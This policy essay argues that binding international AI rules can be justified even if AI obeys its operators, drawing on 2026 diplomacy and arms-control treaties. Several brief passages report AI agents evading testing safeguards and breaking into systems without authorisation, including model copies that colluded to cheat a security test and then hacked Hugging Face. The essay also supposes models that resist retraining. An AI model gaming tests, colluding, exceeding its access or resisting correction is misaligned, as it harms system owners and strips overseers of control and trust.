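# The case for binding international AI rules without assuming that alignment is hard

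## The claim under test and the terms it uses

International AI governance is the attempt to set rules for artificial intelligence that apply across borders. So far it has consisted mostly of declarations, expert panels and voluntary standards. Some scientists, politicians and campaigners want obligations under international law, such as limits on what anyone may build or a duty to let inspectors in. The best-known argument for such obligations is that people may lose control of very capable AI systems, and that a system out of control in one country would endanger all the others.

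A stronger claim is that binding international AI rules are warranted only if alignment is hard. Alignment here means that an AI system pursues what the people directing it intend. If this claim is true, someone who expects engineers to achieve alignment has no reason to want a treaty, and the debate over international law depends on the technical question of how hard alignment is.

Because of the word "only", the claim rules out any justification for a treaty other than hard alignment. Someone can hold the claim and still doubt that hard alignment justifies a treaty, perhaps because no treaty would work. One good reason for one binding rule would therefore refute the claim, provided the reason still holds when AI systems behave exactly as their operators wish. That wouldn't show that the world needs the particular treaty that people worried about alignment have in mind.

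One way to test the claim is to assume, for the sake of argument, that every AI system in every country does what its operator tells it to do, and then see which reasons for binding rules remain. The unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026, which included breaking into real computer systems, count against taking this assumption for granted.

### Obeying the operator and acting well

If a programmer asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass, an aligned agent fixes the bug in the program, while a misaligned one might delete the test. Deleting it satisfies the wording of the request but defeats its purpose.

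Controllable AI is AI that reliably does what its operator instructs, whoever the operator is and whatever the instruction. A controllable agent stops when its operator tells it to, and it also writes a fraudulent invoice when its operator tells it to. It works just as well for a thief who has copied it onto his own machines as for the company that built it. Developers currently train their models to refuse some requests. This is compatible with controllability because the model refuses a customer on the instructions of the developer, who has the final say. Whoever acquires the final say can withdraw those instructions.

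An AI can therefore obey its operator without acting well, or act well without obeying. Suppose an officer orders an armed drone to fire on a peaceful crowd. A controllable drone would fire, while one that acted well would refuse and to that extent be less controllable.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He says an AI system has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, such as by resisting shutdown or misleading the people who test it. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which this happens on such a scale, and people fail so badly to correct it, that rogue systems become the dominant actors on the planet. He counts the alignment problem as solved if people avoid that outcome, build superintelligent agents (far better than any expert at almost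 every mental task) and can safely draw on the main benefits. He treats using those benefits well as a separate matter, so the problem could count as solved even if a totalitarian regime used superintelligent AI mostly in bad ways.

Assuming that all AI is controllable concedes more than assuming that someone has solved alignment in Carlsmith's sense. His definition doesn't require that careful developers can keep pace with reckless ones, or that loss of control never happens later, so one laboratory could solve the problem while a rival still lost control of its own systems. Universal controllability rules out the rival's accident too, so the case for binding rules can't rely on the risk of rogue AI. The assumption still allows people to hand power to AI by choice, because Carlsmith's definition of loss of control leaves out voluntary transfers of power, and an obedient system can hold a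 great deal of delegated authority.

Misuse is harm that a person or state causes on purpose with AI that works as instructed. For example, a gang misuses an agent by directing it to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom. Controllable AI can also go wrong without misuse, as when several operators each give reasonable orders that together produce a result none of them wanted.

Alignment optimism is the view that people can make advanced AI controllable with ordinary effort, and alignment pessimism is the view that doing so is very hard. An engineer who expects testing, monitoring and repair to keep AI agents under control, roughly as those methods made airliners dependable, is an optimist. Because this optimism is about engineering, the same engineer can still be very worried about what a dictator or a terrorist would do with the technology.

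### What makes an international rule binding

In this report, a rule is binding when international law obliges a state to follow it and a breach makes that state legally responsible. Other states may then demand that it end the breach and repair the damage, and in some circumstances they may take countermeasures.

The most familiar kind of binding international rule is a treaty, which binds only the states that join it. The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI and human rights is an example.

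A practice becomes customary law when states follow it consistently and do so because they regard it as law. It then binds even states that never signed anything. AI is too new to have much custom of its own, but older customary rules apply to it. For example, an army must distinguish civilians from combatants whether a soldier or an AI model picks the targets. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites General Assembly resolutions stressing that international law applies to military uses of AI.

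Third, the UN Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member state, because members agree in the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. In a hypothetical AI case, the Council could order all states to make it a crime to supply AI tools to groups that seek biological weapons. Any of the five permanent members can veto such a decision, and they include the United States and China, so the Council can act only if both of the leading AI powers tolerate it.

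Resolutions of the General Assembly, where every member has one vote, generally do not bind states in this way. In August 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (Chatham House, 2025) called this arrangement "mostly powerless" though potentially useful for setting agendas. The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*, a register of AI policy documents, lists eleven entries under the UN and multilateral heading and describes none of them as legally binding.

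A voluntary pledge creates no legal duty between states. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of several technology companies unveiled an accord at the White House. According to a column in The Indian Express, *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, the companies promised to monitor their own models, have a separate team check that monitoring, bring in outside auditors and put independent board members in charge of oversight. Trump called the pledges "morally binding", but if a company abandoned them, neither it nor the United States would break any international obligation.

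Domestic law binds people and companies inside one jurisdiction. China, for example, requires companies to label synthetic content. A Chinese firm that ignores the requirement breaks the law, but if China repealed it, no other government would have a legal complaint. The European Union's AI legislation is a mixed case, because member states have bound themselves to one another by treaty, but the legislation places no duty on the US or Chinese governments. A treaty on AI would usually work through domestic law, and would add each state's promise to the others that it will pass certain laws, enforce them and keep them in force.

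We can also infer little about how demanding or specific a rule is from whether it is binding. A treaty can be so vague that almost any conduct complies with it, and voluntary norms can be quite exact. In 2015, a UN expert group agreed on eleven norms for state conduct in cyberspace, including one that states should not attack critical infrastructure. The General Assembly endorsed them, but The Indian Express notes that they remain voluntary.

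### AI diplomacy from September to November 2026

In September 2025, a group of former heads of state, Nobel laureates and AI researchers asked governments to agree on binding "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. According to Fast Company (2025), they cited the risks of engineered pandemics, mass disinformation, human rights abuses and the loss of human oversight. Diplomatic activity surged in the autumn of 2026, but none of the initiatives below produced a binding global rule.

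It began on 21 September with a joint statement that the office of the President of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, led it. Press reports differ on how many leaders signed the statement and what it says. Twenty-two signed at the launch. They were the President of the European Commission and 21 leaders from 20 countries, including two from Finland. The leaders called on companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

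The statement does not contain the word "binding", although Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, described it as a call for binding government oversight. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) correctly reports that the statement creates no agency, thresholds or global testing regime. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed the statement at its launch.

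The reasons in the statement are largely about loss of control. Its concrete evidence is that AI systems had recently evaded testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained access to systems without authorisation. The leaders also wanted to avoid widening the gap between countries' access to AI's benefits, but they did not mention biological weapons. Around the launch, however, the Romanian DCNews report *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman"*, which draws on Politico, named biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous killer robots as the three major dangers.

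Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went somewhat further five days later. He told the General Assembly that states should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention, as Garekar explains, is a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions, like the UN convention on climate change. It would be binding, but its first text might require rather little and leave the detail for later. Balakrishnan listed three dangers: loss of control over autonomous systems, misuse by rogue actors to make weapons of mass destruction, and political and socio-economic disruption. The second would remain even if AI were controllable, and so would much of the third. He also thought it was too late to call for a halt to AI development, so he was not proposing a pause.

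The American government, by contrast, rejected any centralised international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, stated this position at the Security Council in September, and the voluntary White House accord followed within days. The government was still willing to deal directly with China. After Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in September, the two governments agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

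Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but a formal meeting of the new dialogue remains unconfirmed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before travelling to Shenzhen that the two sides would advance the dialogue there. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, its aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and let each side alert the other to serious incidents. The accounts in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, and in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cover the two leaders and don't mention a session of the dialogue.

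What came out of Shenzhen, by Bessent's account, was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. He announced it in a television interview, and nothing he said suggests that the two governments meant to create a legal obligation. The agreement also shows that "human control" has two meanings. In the Finnish and Norwegian statement the phrase is mainly about systems that do things nobody authorised. A promise to keep a person involved in major military operations is about how much authority commanders choose to delegate, and that question would remain if every weapon obeyed perfectly. (Talks in Geneva on a treaty covering autonomous weapons have yet to produce one.)

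Companies as well as governments signed the Paris Call, a declaration that President Emmanuel Macron of France launched on 9 November. Signatories agreed to work on common evaluations of advanced models. ABC Color reported in *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) that these would cover loss of control and malicious uses, especially cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed and promised mechanisms to shut down their systems. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

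Two weeks later the UN and Barbados hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, in the Berliner Zeitung, stressed that the closing declaration was a political appeal without firm financial commitments, and that Guterres wanted compatible national approaches instead of one global model. There was no evidence of American or Chinese support.

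Much of what Guterres and his host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said in Bridgetown was about power, though Guterres also mentioned systems that behave in ways their developers did not always anticipate. He warned that power was moving from states to a small number of companies and individuals, and that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon was concentrated in two countries and a few firms, as dpa-AFX reported in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Mottley said an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and she wanted buyers like her government to have a switch to turn such systems off. Part of her worry is about agents that misbehave, but Guterres's complaint about concentrated power would be just as strong if every system did exactly what its owner wanted.

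## The argument that only alignment pessimists need binding rules

The claim that binding rules make sense only if alignment is hard rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Binding international rules on AI are costly, so only a grave harm that crosses borders can justify one.
2. Loss of control over AI is the only harm of that kind.
3. If AI is controllable, nobody loses control of it.

It follows that if AI is controllable, nothing justifies a binding rule. The argument is valid, and premise 3 is nearly true by definition if we assume that every AI system obeys its operator. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject premise 1 or premise 2.

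### Who holds the premises

The writers who come closest to this argument each hold only part of it. On the benefits lost by slowing AI, Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, supports faster development largely because he expects it to bring billions of people alive today quicker medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider range of products. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* adds that, in simple economic models, AI able to replace human labour would raise growth rates at least tenfold. The essay argues that AI would then drive most improvements in living standards, so stopping it would be almost the same as stopping technology. It compares a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880.

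These arguments are about what would be lost by stopping AI development, and they apply less well to some rules than to others. Even a slowdown can leave room for a lot of growth. Rodriguez and Cox summarise *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues. In it, the United States and China strike a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040, and the economy still grows extremely fast. A duty to report serious AI incidents to other governments would sacrifice far less than a slowdown. So premise 1 is plausible for a halt, but it is about binding rules in general, and most possible binding rules would not halt development.

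The economics blogger Nicholas Decker is the clearest example of someone who opposes a pause because he is optimistic about alignment. In *AI Alignment is the Default*, he criticises the plan in *AI 2040* by arguing that alignment research consists of patching particular bugs, which people can't do in any depth without contact with the systems that have them. He compares it to aviation safety, where engineers find metal fatigue in an engine, introduce inspections and move on to the next fault. But he also makes two objections that would be just as good if alignment were hard: the necessary cooperation is impractical, and slowing down would let less careful companies catch up, so a monopoly would be preferable.

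Other people have become more optimistic too. *Against doom and pause AI* quotes a forecast that ordinary research has a good chance of solving alignment for agents like today's within ten years. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. But the same article quotes Jan Leike, Anthropic's alignment science lead, as saying researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet.

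Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker in Hell* replies to Decker by pointing to the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. About 1,200 copies of OpenAI's models were supposed to work separately on a security test, but they shared a message board and looked for ways to cheat. Several hundred of them then joined in hacking the platform. The models had already been through ordinary alignment training, although the essay concedes that bad habits from one kind of training may not spread to other settings. It would be rash to treat the condition in premise 3 as a forecast.

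Premise 2 is much harder to attribute to anyone. In his 2026 essay *2023*, the policy writer Dean Ball rejects bans and pauses because he finds an AI takeover highly unlikely. He argues that intelligence isn't the only thing that limits power. An AI trying to take over would also need capital, slow experiments on systems that no one can predict by reasoning alone, and knowledge that exists only inside particular organisations. He stresses that this argument doesn't depend on alignment, since he expects even a misaligned AI without any safeguards to fail.

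But Ball also expects malicious use of AI to cause harms "some of which might very well be catastrophic". He thinks "a technocratic regime of some kind" can deal with them, and leaves open whether it would be national or international. So a prominent opponent of bans denies premise 2. His two views are consistent, because a person needs far less to cause a catastrophe than to conquer the world.

### The value of a rule

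The mistake in moving from "no halt" to "no rule" is easier to see with some arithmetic. We can write the value of a rule as the expected harm it prevents, minus what it costs:

$$V = \sum_i p_i L_i r_i - C$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of harm $i$ without the rule, $L_i$ is the loss if that harm occurs, $r_i$ is the share of the risk that the rule removes, and $C$ is the rule's cost. The sum covers every harm that the rule affects. $r_i$ can be negative, because a rule can make some harms more likely. If Decker is right that slowing down helps reckless companies, the sum for a slowdown has at least one negative term.

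In this example, where all the numbers are invented, loss of control and catastrophic misuse would each cause a loss of 100. The chance of catastrophic misuse is 5%. A halt on AI development would cause a loss of 20 and cut both risks by 80%. A narrow rule against misuse would cause a loss of 2, halve the misuse risk and leave the risk of loss of control unchanged.

If the risk of losing control is zero, the halt is worth 0.05 × 100 × 0.8 − 20 = −16. The narrow rule is worth 0.05 × 100 × 0.5 − 2 = +0.5. Raising the risk of losing control changes only the halt's value:

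| Chance of losing control | Value of the halt | Value of the narrow rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | −16 | +0.5 |
| 5% | −12 | +0.5 |
| 20% | 0 | +0.5 |
| 40% | +16 | +0.5 |

With these numbers, someone whose estimate falls from 40% to 5%, about as far as Dalrymple's did, should switch from supporting the halt to opposing it, but they have no reason to change their mind about the narrow rule.

The optimist may even have a stronger reason than the pessimist to want the narrow rule. Suppose the pessimist gets the halt, which cuts the misuse risk from 5% to 1%. Adding the narrow rule would then prevent an expected loss of only 0.5 at a cost of 2, so it wouldn't be worth adding. Without a halt, the misuse risk stays at 5%, and the narrow rule would prevent a larger expected loss.

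A value of +0.5 is a small margin, though. The narrow rule would be worth zero if the chance of misuse were 4%, and −0.75 if domestic laws had already halved the risk. No one knows the real probabilities to within a percentage point, so the example doesn't show that any actual rule is worth having. But it does show that optimism about alignment can be a good reason to reject a halt without being a good reason to reject every rule.

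There are also options between the two. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that a wiser civilisation would at least be "building the brakes", meaning that it would give itself the ability to restrain AI development if stronger evidence of danger appeared. Preparing to stop costs much less than stopping. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 5% could therefore reject a halt today and still want governments to be able to agree on one later. (With controllable AI this particular benefit disappears, so it can't help the case under examination here.)

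How large $L$ should be is partly an ethical question. If extinction counts as the loss of all future generations, a tiny reduction in its probability can justify almost any delay. Barnett bases his case on people alive today rather than on effects over billions of years. That choice considerably weakens the case for a long halt but only slightly weakens the case for a rule against misuse, because an engineered pandemic would kill the people he wants AI to benefit.

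### Why alignment can make misuse easier

The example has so far assumed that making AI controllable eliminates the risk of losing control and leaves other risks unchanged. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, give a reason to think that the risk of misuse would rise. They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. A would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with an AGI that doesn't reliably pursue his goals, and alignment techniques make AI predictable and useful, as he needs it to be.

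The philosopher Simon Friederich makes a stronger version of this argument. He holds that fully aligned AGI by definition tries to do whatever its operators want, even if they want to dominate everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on whose goals the system shares. If it shares the goals of every being whose interests matter morally, there are no outsiders for it to mistreat. They also distinguish static alignment, in which the system's goals match those people's goals now, from dynamic alignment, in which the match continues as their goals change. A statically aligned system is less useful for a long plot because its goals and the plotter's can come to differ.

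Controllable AI is dynamically aligned, meaning that it follows the goals of whoever operates it, and this is the kind of alignment most open to misuse. The main alignment techniques also don't determine who benefits. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Constitutional AI gets the feedback from another model. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, and can make the model more honest or less honest. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method makes it easier to train "pernicious systems".

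The techniques a person can exploit depend on their access to a model. Anyone who can send it text can try to trick it into misbehaving. Retraining it requires a service that permits retraining or a copy of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internals, so only the developer, someone who has stolen the weights or someone with an open-weight model can use it.

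I find no measurement here of how much any technique has raised the risk, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative". They cover only a few techniques and don't conclude that researchers should abandon alignment. But even a small effect could matter. In the invented example, if making AI controllable raised the chance of misuse from 5% to 6%, the narrow rule's value would double to +1, while the halt would still be worth −15.2.

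They are more confident about governance than about technical fixes. Independent risk assessments, clearer liability and customer identity checks can each reduce misuse or loss of control without obviously increasing the other, so an optimist and a pessimist could support the same measure for different reasons. That would not show that the measure needs to be international, let alone binding.

### The reply that aligned models will refuse

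An optimist can answer that an aligned model will refuse to help a terrorist, so alignment also prevents misuse. This answer has some merit, since commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that GPT-4 resisted giving harmful answers even when its designers asked for them.

But a model refuses only as long as whoever controls it wants it to, and a small amount of further training can undo the refusal. The protection therefore depends on the developer's good will and its ability to secure the weights, and a government can coerce the developer. Refusal lowers the risk from ordinary customers but does much less to lower the risk from states and the companies themselves.

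Developers could instead build models that refuse to be misused by anyone, including the developers themselves, and that resist retraining. Such an AGI might well succeed in resisting misuse, but it wouldn't be controllable. It would lack what safety researchers call corrigibility, the property of letting people correct a system after they have built it. If the developers had got the AGI's values slightly wrong, nobody could correct those values, and the danger of losing control would return.

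Even if every careful developer built models that refuse some requests, a less careful one could sell an obedient model, and many customers would prefer it. To stop this, governments in every country that can build such models would have to require developers to make their models refuse. Anyone who proposes refusals as the solution therefore comes close to recommending a binding rule.

Ball has a serious objection to that rule. He argues that alignment forces developers to make ethical and political choices, that the US Constitution protects these choices as expression, and that governments must not decide what counts as alignment. He doesn't extend the objection to activities such as building data centres. It would probably apply less strongly to a rule requiring developers to protect their weights from theft than to a rule about what their models must refuse.

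### The reply that superintelligence will solve the rest

Some people also hope that aligned superintelligence will solve whatever problems alignment leaves behind. In 2026, members of online AI safety forums debated this in discussions of "post-alignment problems", the dangers that would remain after researchers had solved alignment. They listed dangers such as misuse, AI-assisted coups, permanent mass unemployment, the mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer, and "moral error", in which people commit the world to mistaken values for the long term.

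Some advocates of a pause claim that we can't leave these problems to superintelligence, because its values will be either fixed or open to change. If they are fixed, people have to settle the difficult moral questions before building it. If they are open to change, the first person to control it could use it to seize power, and giving everyone access would only let more people do enormous harm.

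Critics suggested a middle course, in which a superintelligence could refuse to help with power grabs but let people change its values through a legitimate process that many parties had approved. The pause advocates replied that nobody knows how to build this. I think the middle course shows that the dilemma isn't strict, but it also requires people to agree on what the legitimate process is, and an AI company can't settle that between governments.

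The hope also depends on whose problems the superintelligence solves. If it obeys a dictator, who does not see his own rule as a problem, it will help him stay in power.

A rescue could also be slow. A system might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it. Ball's argument that intelligence can't replace slow experiments counts against both a quick takeover and a quick rescue. If the rescue comes eventually, some rules may be needed only until then, which would be a good reason to give them an expiry or review date.

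Pause advocates go further and would rather stop to gain time for every unsolved problem than try to solve each one in a hurry, because any one of them could ruin the future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has drafted a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, has also said that a halt would serve purposes other than preventing loss of control. In the invented example, one misuse risk adds 4 to the benefits of a halt whose drawbacks total 20. Five separate risks of that size would make the benefits equal the drawbacks even with no risk of losing control. So even a complete optimist about alignment could, in principle, favour a halt.

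A halt would first have to be compared with the alternatives. Five narrow rules worth +0.5 each would be better than a halt worth nothing. The pause advocates doubt that anyone could find and adopt all the separate solutions in time, and they expect a pause to be easier, though some admit they are unsure that campaigning for one is the best use of effort. Their doubt is reasonable for moral error, since it's hard to imagine an enforceable rule against being wrong about ethics. It is much less obviously reasonable for misuse, because governments already make rules about dangerous materials and criminal conduct.

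### Five conditions for a binding rule

To refute the claim that only hard alignment can justify binding rules, a rule has to be worth having for reasons that obedient AI leaves in place. It also has to achieve something that governments and companies wouldn't achieve without it. That gives five conditions:

1. The harm survives controllable AI. A criminal who directs an obedient agent to rob a bank meets this condition, while an agent that breaks out of a test against its operator's wishes doesn't.
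2. The harm crosses borders. If a city uses a bad model to assign school places, the victims are its own residents and national law can deal with it.
3. Separate or voluntary action doesn't prevent the harm. A country that can protect itself by inspecting the AI products on its own market doesn't need a promise from anyone else.
4. An enforceable rule can reduce the harm. Other states have to be able to notice a breach and do something about it.
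5. The reduction in harm outweighs the rule's costs. These include the benefits of AI that people give up, the expense and intrusion of enforcement, and any new danger that the rule creates.

In the formula, condition 1 removes loss of control from the sum. Condition 3 means that $p$ is the risk that remains after states and companies have done what they would do anyway. This is often much smaller than the risk people quote when they call for a treaty. Condition 4 requires $r$ to be above zero in practice, and condition 5 requires $V$ to be positive. A harm can easily meet the first three conditions and fail the fourth, in which case it is a serious international problem that a treaty can't fix.

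## Treaties that restricted technologies under full human control

States have accepted binding limits on battleships, nerve gas, and nuclear, biological and laser weapons, even though people decide when to use them. Biological weapons are a partial exception to human control, because an infection can spread further than the attacker intended, but the treaty against them also covers attacks that go to plan. In each case governments feared what other governments would do with weapons that worked. Anyone who thinks binding rules on AI are justified only if alignment is hard therefore has to explain why AI differs from these weapons. They could point out that several of the treaties failed badly and that AI is harder to inspect than a battleship.

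### Five treaties and how states behaved under them

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were in an expensive race to build battleships, and a naval war in the Pacific looked possible. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to cap the total tonnage of their largest warships. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships, and Japan 315,000. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model treaty against superintelligence from If Anyone Builds It, notes that the 1922 text lists by name the ships to be scrapped.

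The naval treaty had no inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) shows from official records of the time that governments expected spies and newspapers to notice a new battleship, which took years to build, usually in the open. The treaty held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, though spending on other arms continued. Spies were worse at measuring small excesses, and Italy and Japan built cruisers over the tonnage limit. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits on total tonnage lapsed at the end of 1936.

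The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 came from the fear that many more countries would get the bomb and that each new owner would make nuclear war more likely. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian nuclear plants, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 kept theirs and promised to negotiate disarmament, but they haven't disarmed.

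The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and people generally credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining, and North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors while a party to the treaty, and came close to a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War. In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its inspection duties, and within two weeks Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

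The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins for hostile purposes. It has no inspectorate, but a state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three depositaries, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and only in 1992 did Boris Yeltsin's government admit to the programme. Negotiators spent the 1990s drafting an inspection protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001.

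The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has the same kind of prohibition but much stronger checks. Its 193 parties must declare and destroy their stockpiles and open relevant chemical plants to inspectors from a permanent organisation in The Hague. By July 2023 they had destroyed all the declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013 and then used sarin and chlorine against its own people, according to the organisation's investigators. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, which Russia denies. The convention's strongest tool is the "challenge inspection", which any party can demand at short notice almost anywhere in another party's territory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes, from a 2021 source, that nobody had ever held one, so even these accusations had not led to one.

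The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers restricted a weapon that armies had barely begun to field. Campaigners feared that cheap portable lasers would permanently blind large numbers of soldiers. States that join may not use or transfer lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. They may still research and own them, and there are no inspections. There has been no confirmed use of a prohibited laser in battle, but it's hard to say how much the protocol contributed to this, since few armies seem to have wanted the weapon much.

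### How states left other treaties

Several other arms control treaties have ended or lost members. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences, because each side would probably have responded to better defences on the other side by building more missiles. The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, and admitted the violation in 1989. The United States withdrew in June 2002 because it wanted to build defences the treaty prohibited.

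The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, with inspectors from each side observing the other. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and each side then relied on its own intelligence. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

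Five European states have left the 1997 convention against anti-personnel landmines, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined. Withdrawal took effect for Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 December 2025, for Finland on 10 January 2026 and for Poland on 20 February 2026. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention. Other parties objected because the convention has no provision for suspension and a state at war can't complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

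These treaties bind a state only while it is a member, and it can lawfully leave by giving the required notice, which is three to six months for most of them. The notice period gives other states some time to respond, which helps more when the weapon takes years to build than when it takes weeks.

### Why states rarely accept inspections

Arms races are expensive, and rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to limit their weapons. Coe and Vaynman's theory is that such agreements are rare because inspectors learn too much. An agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned to attack. They think the usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, is incomplete because a state that wants others to believe it can allow inspections.

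They model a state that could arm in secret and a rival that watches it. In slightly simplified notation, the first state keeps its promise if

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G-k$$

Here $\lambda$ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in one period, $\tau$ is the chance that the rival detects a programme that hasn't yet succeeded, and $k$ is what the programme costs. $G$ is the cheat's gain from having the weapon, $S$ is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and $\delta$ is the weight they give to the next period. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

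As an invented example, let $\delta$ be close to 1, $\lambda$ = 0.1, $S$ = 10, $k$ = 1 and $G$ = 50. The left side is 1 + 9$\tau$ and the right side is 4, so the rival needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting the programme. A more valuable weapon requires closer monitoring, so if the weapon is worth 80 instead of 50, the rival needs at least a two-in-three chance.

A state can sometimes detect a rival's cheating with its own spies or satellites, as with battleships. Otherwise the rival must grant access, which raises $\tau$ but may also show the inspecting state how to win a war. A deal is impossible if the least openness that would expose cheating is more than the inspected state can safely allow.

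Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest example. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. It most heavily protected presidential palaces and the offices of the agency that both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he had something to hide, which led to a war that full inspections might have prevented.

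The INF Treaty shows that better-designed inspections can help. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The two sides settled on much narrower access. At one Soviet missile plant, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of the prohibited type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

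### Civilian technology that looks military

Almost every weapon shares technology with civilian products, and in *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask when that prevents an agreement. They consider how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. States need closer inspection if the uses look alike, but if the technology is widespread, an inspector checking one weapon will see many other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to fail for technologies with both problems, which they place in a "dead zone".

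They applied this to 24 military technologies, some of them in more than one period. Their classification of the technologies in the five treaties is roughly as follows:

| Technology | Can observers tell military from civilian uses? | Who uses it widely? | How states check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warships and other vessels | Yes | Armed forces and civilians | Own intelligence |
| Nuclear | No | Neither | Intrusive inspection |
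| Biological (since 1953) | No | Civilians | No agreed verification |
| Chemical | No | Civilians | Intrusive inspection |
| Lasers | Yes | Armed forces and civilians | Own intelligence |

A plant that makes nuclear reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb, so only inspectors inside it can tell which it is making. States tolerated those inspectors because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks, aircraft or the rest of its economy.

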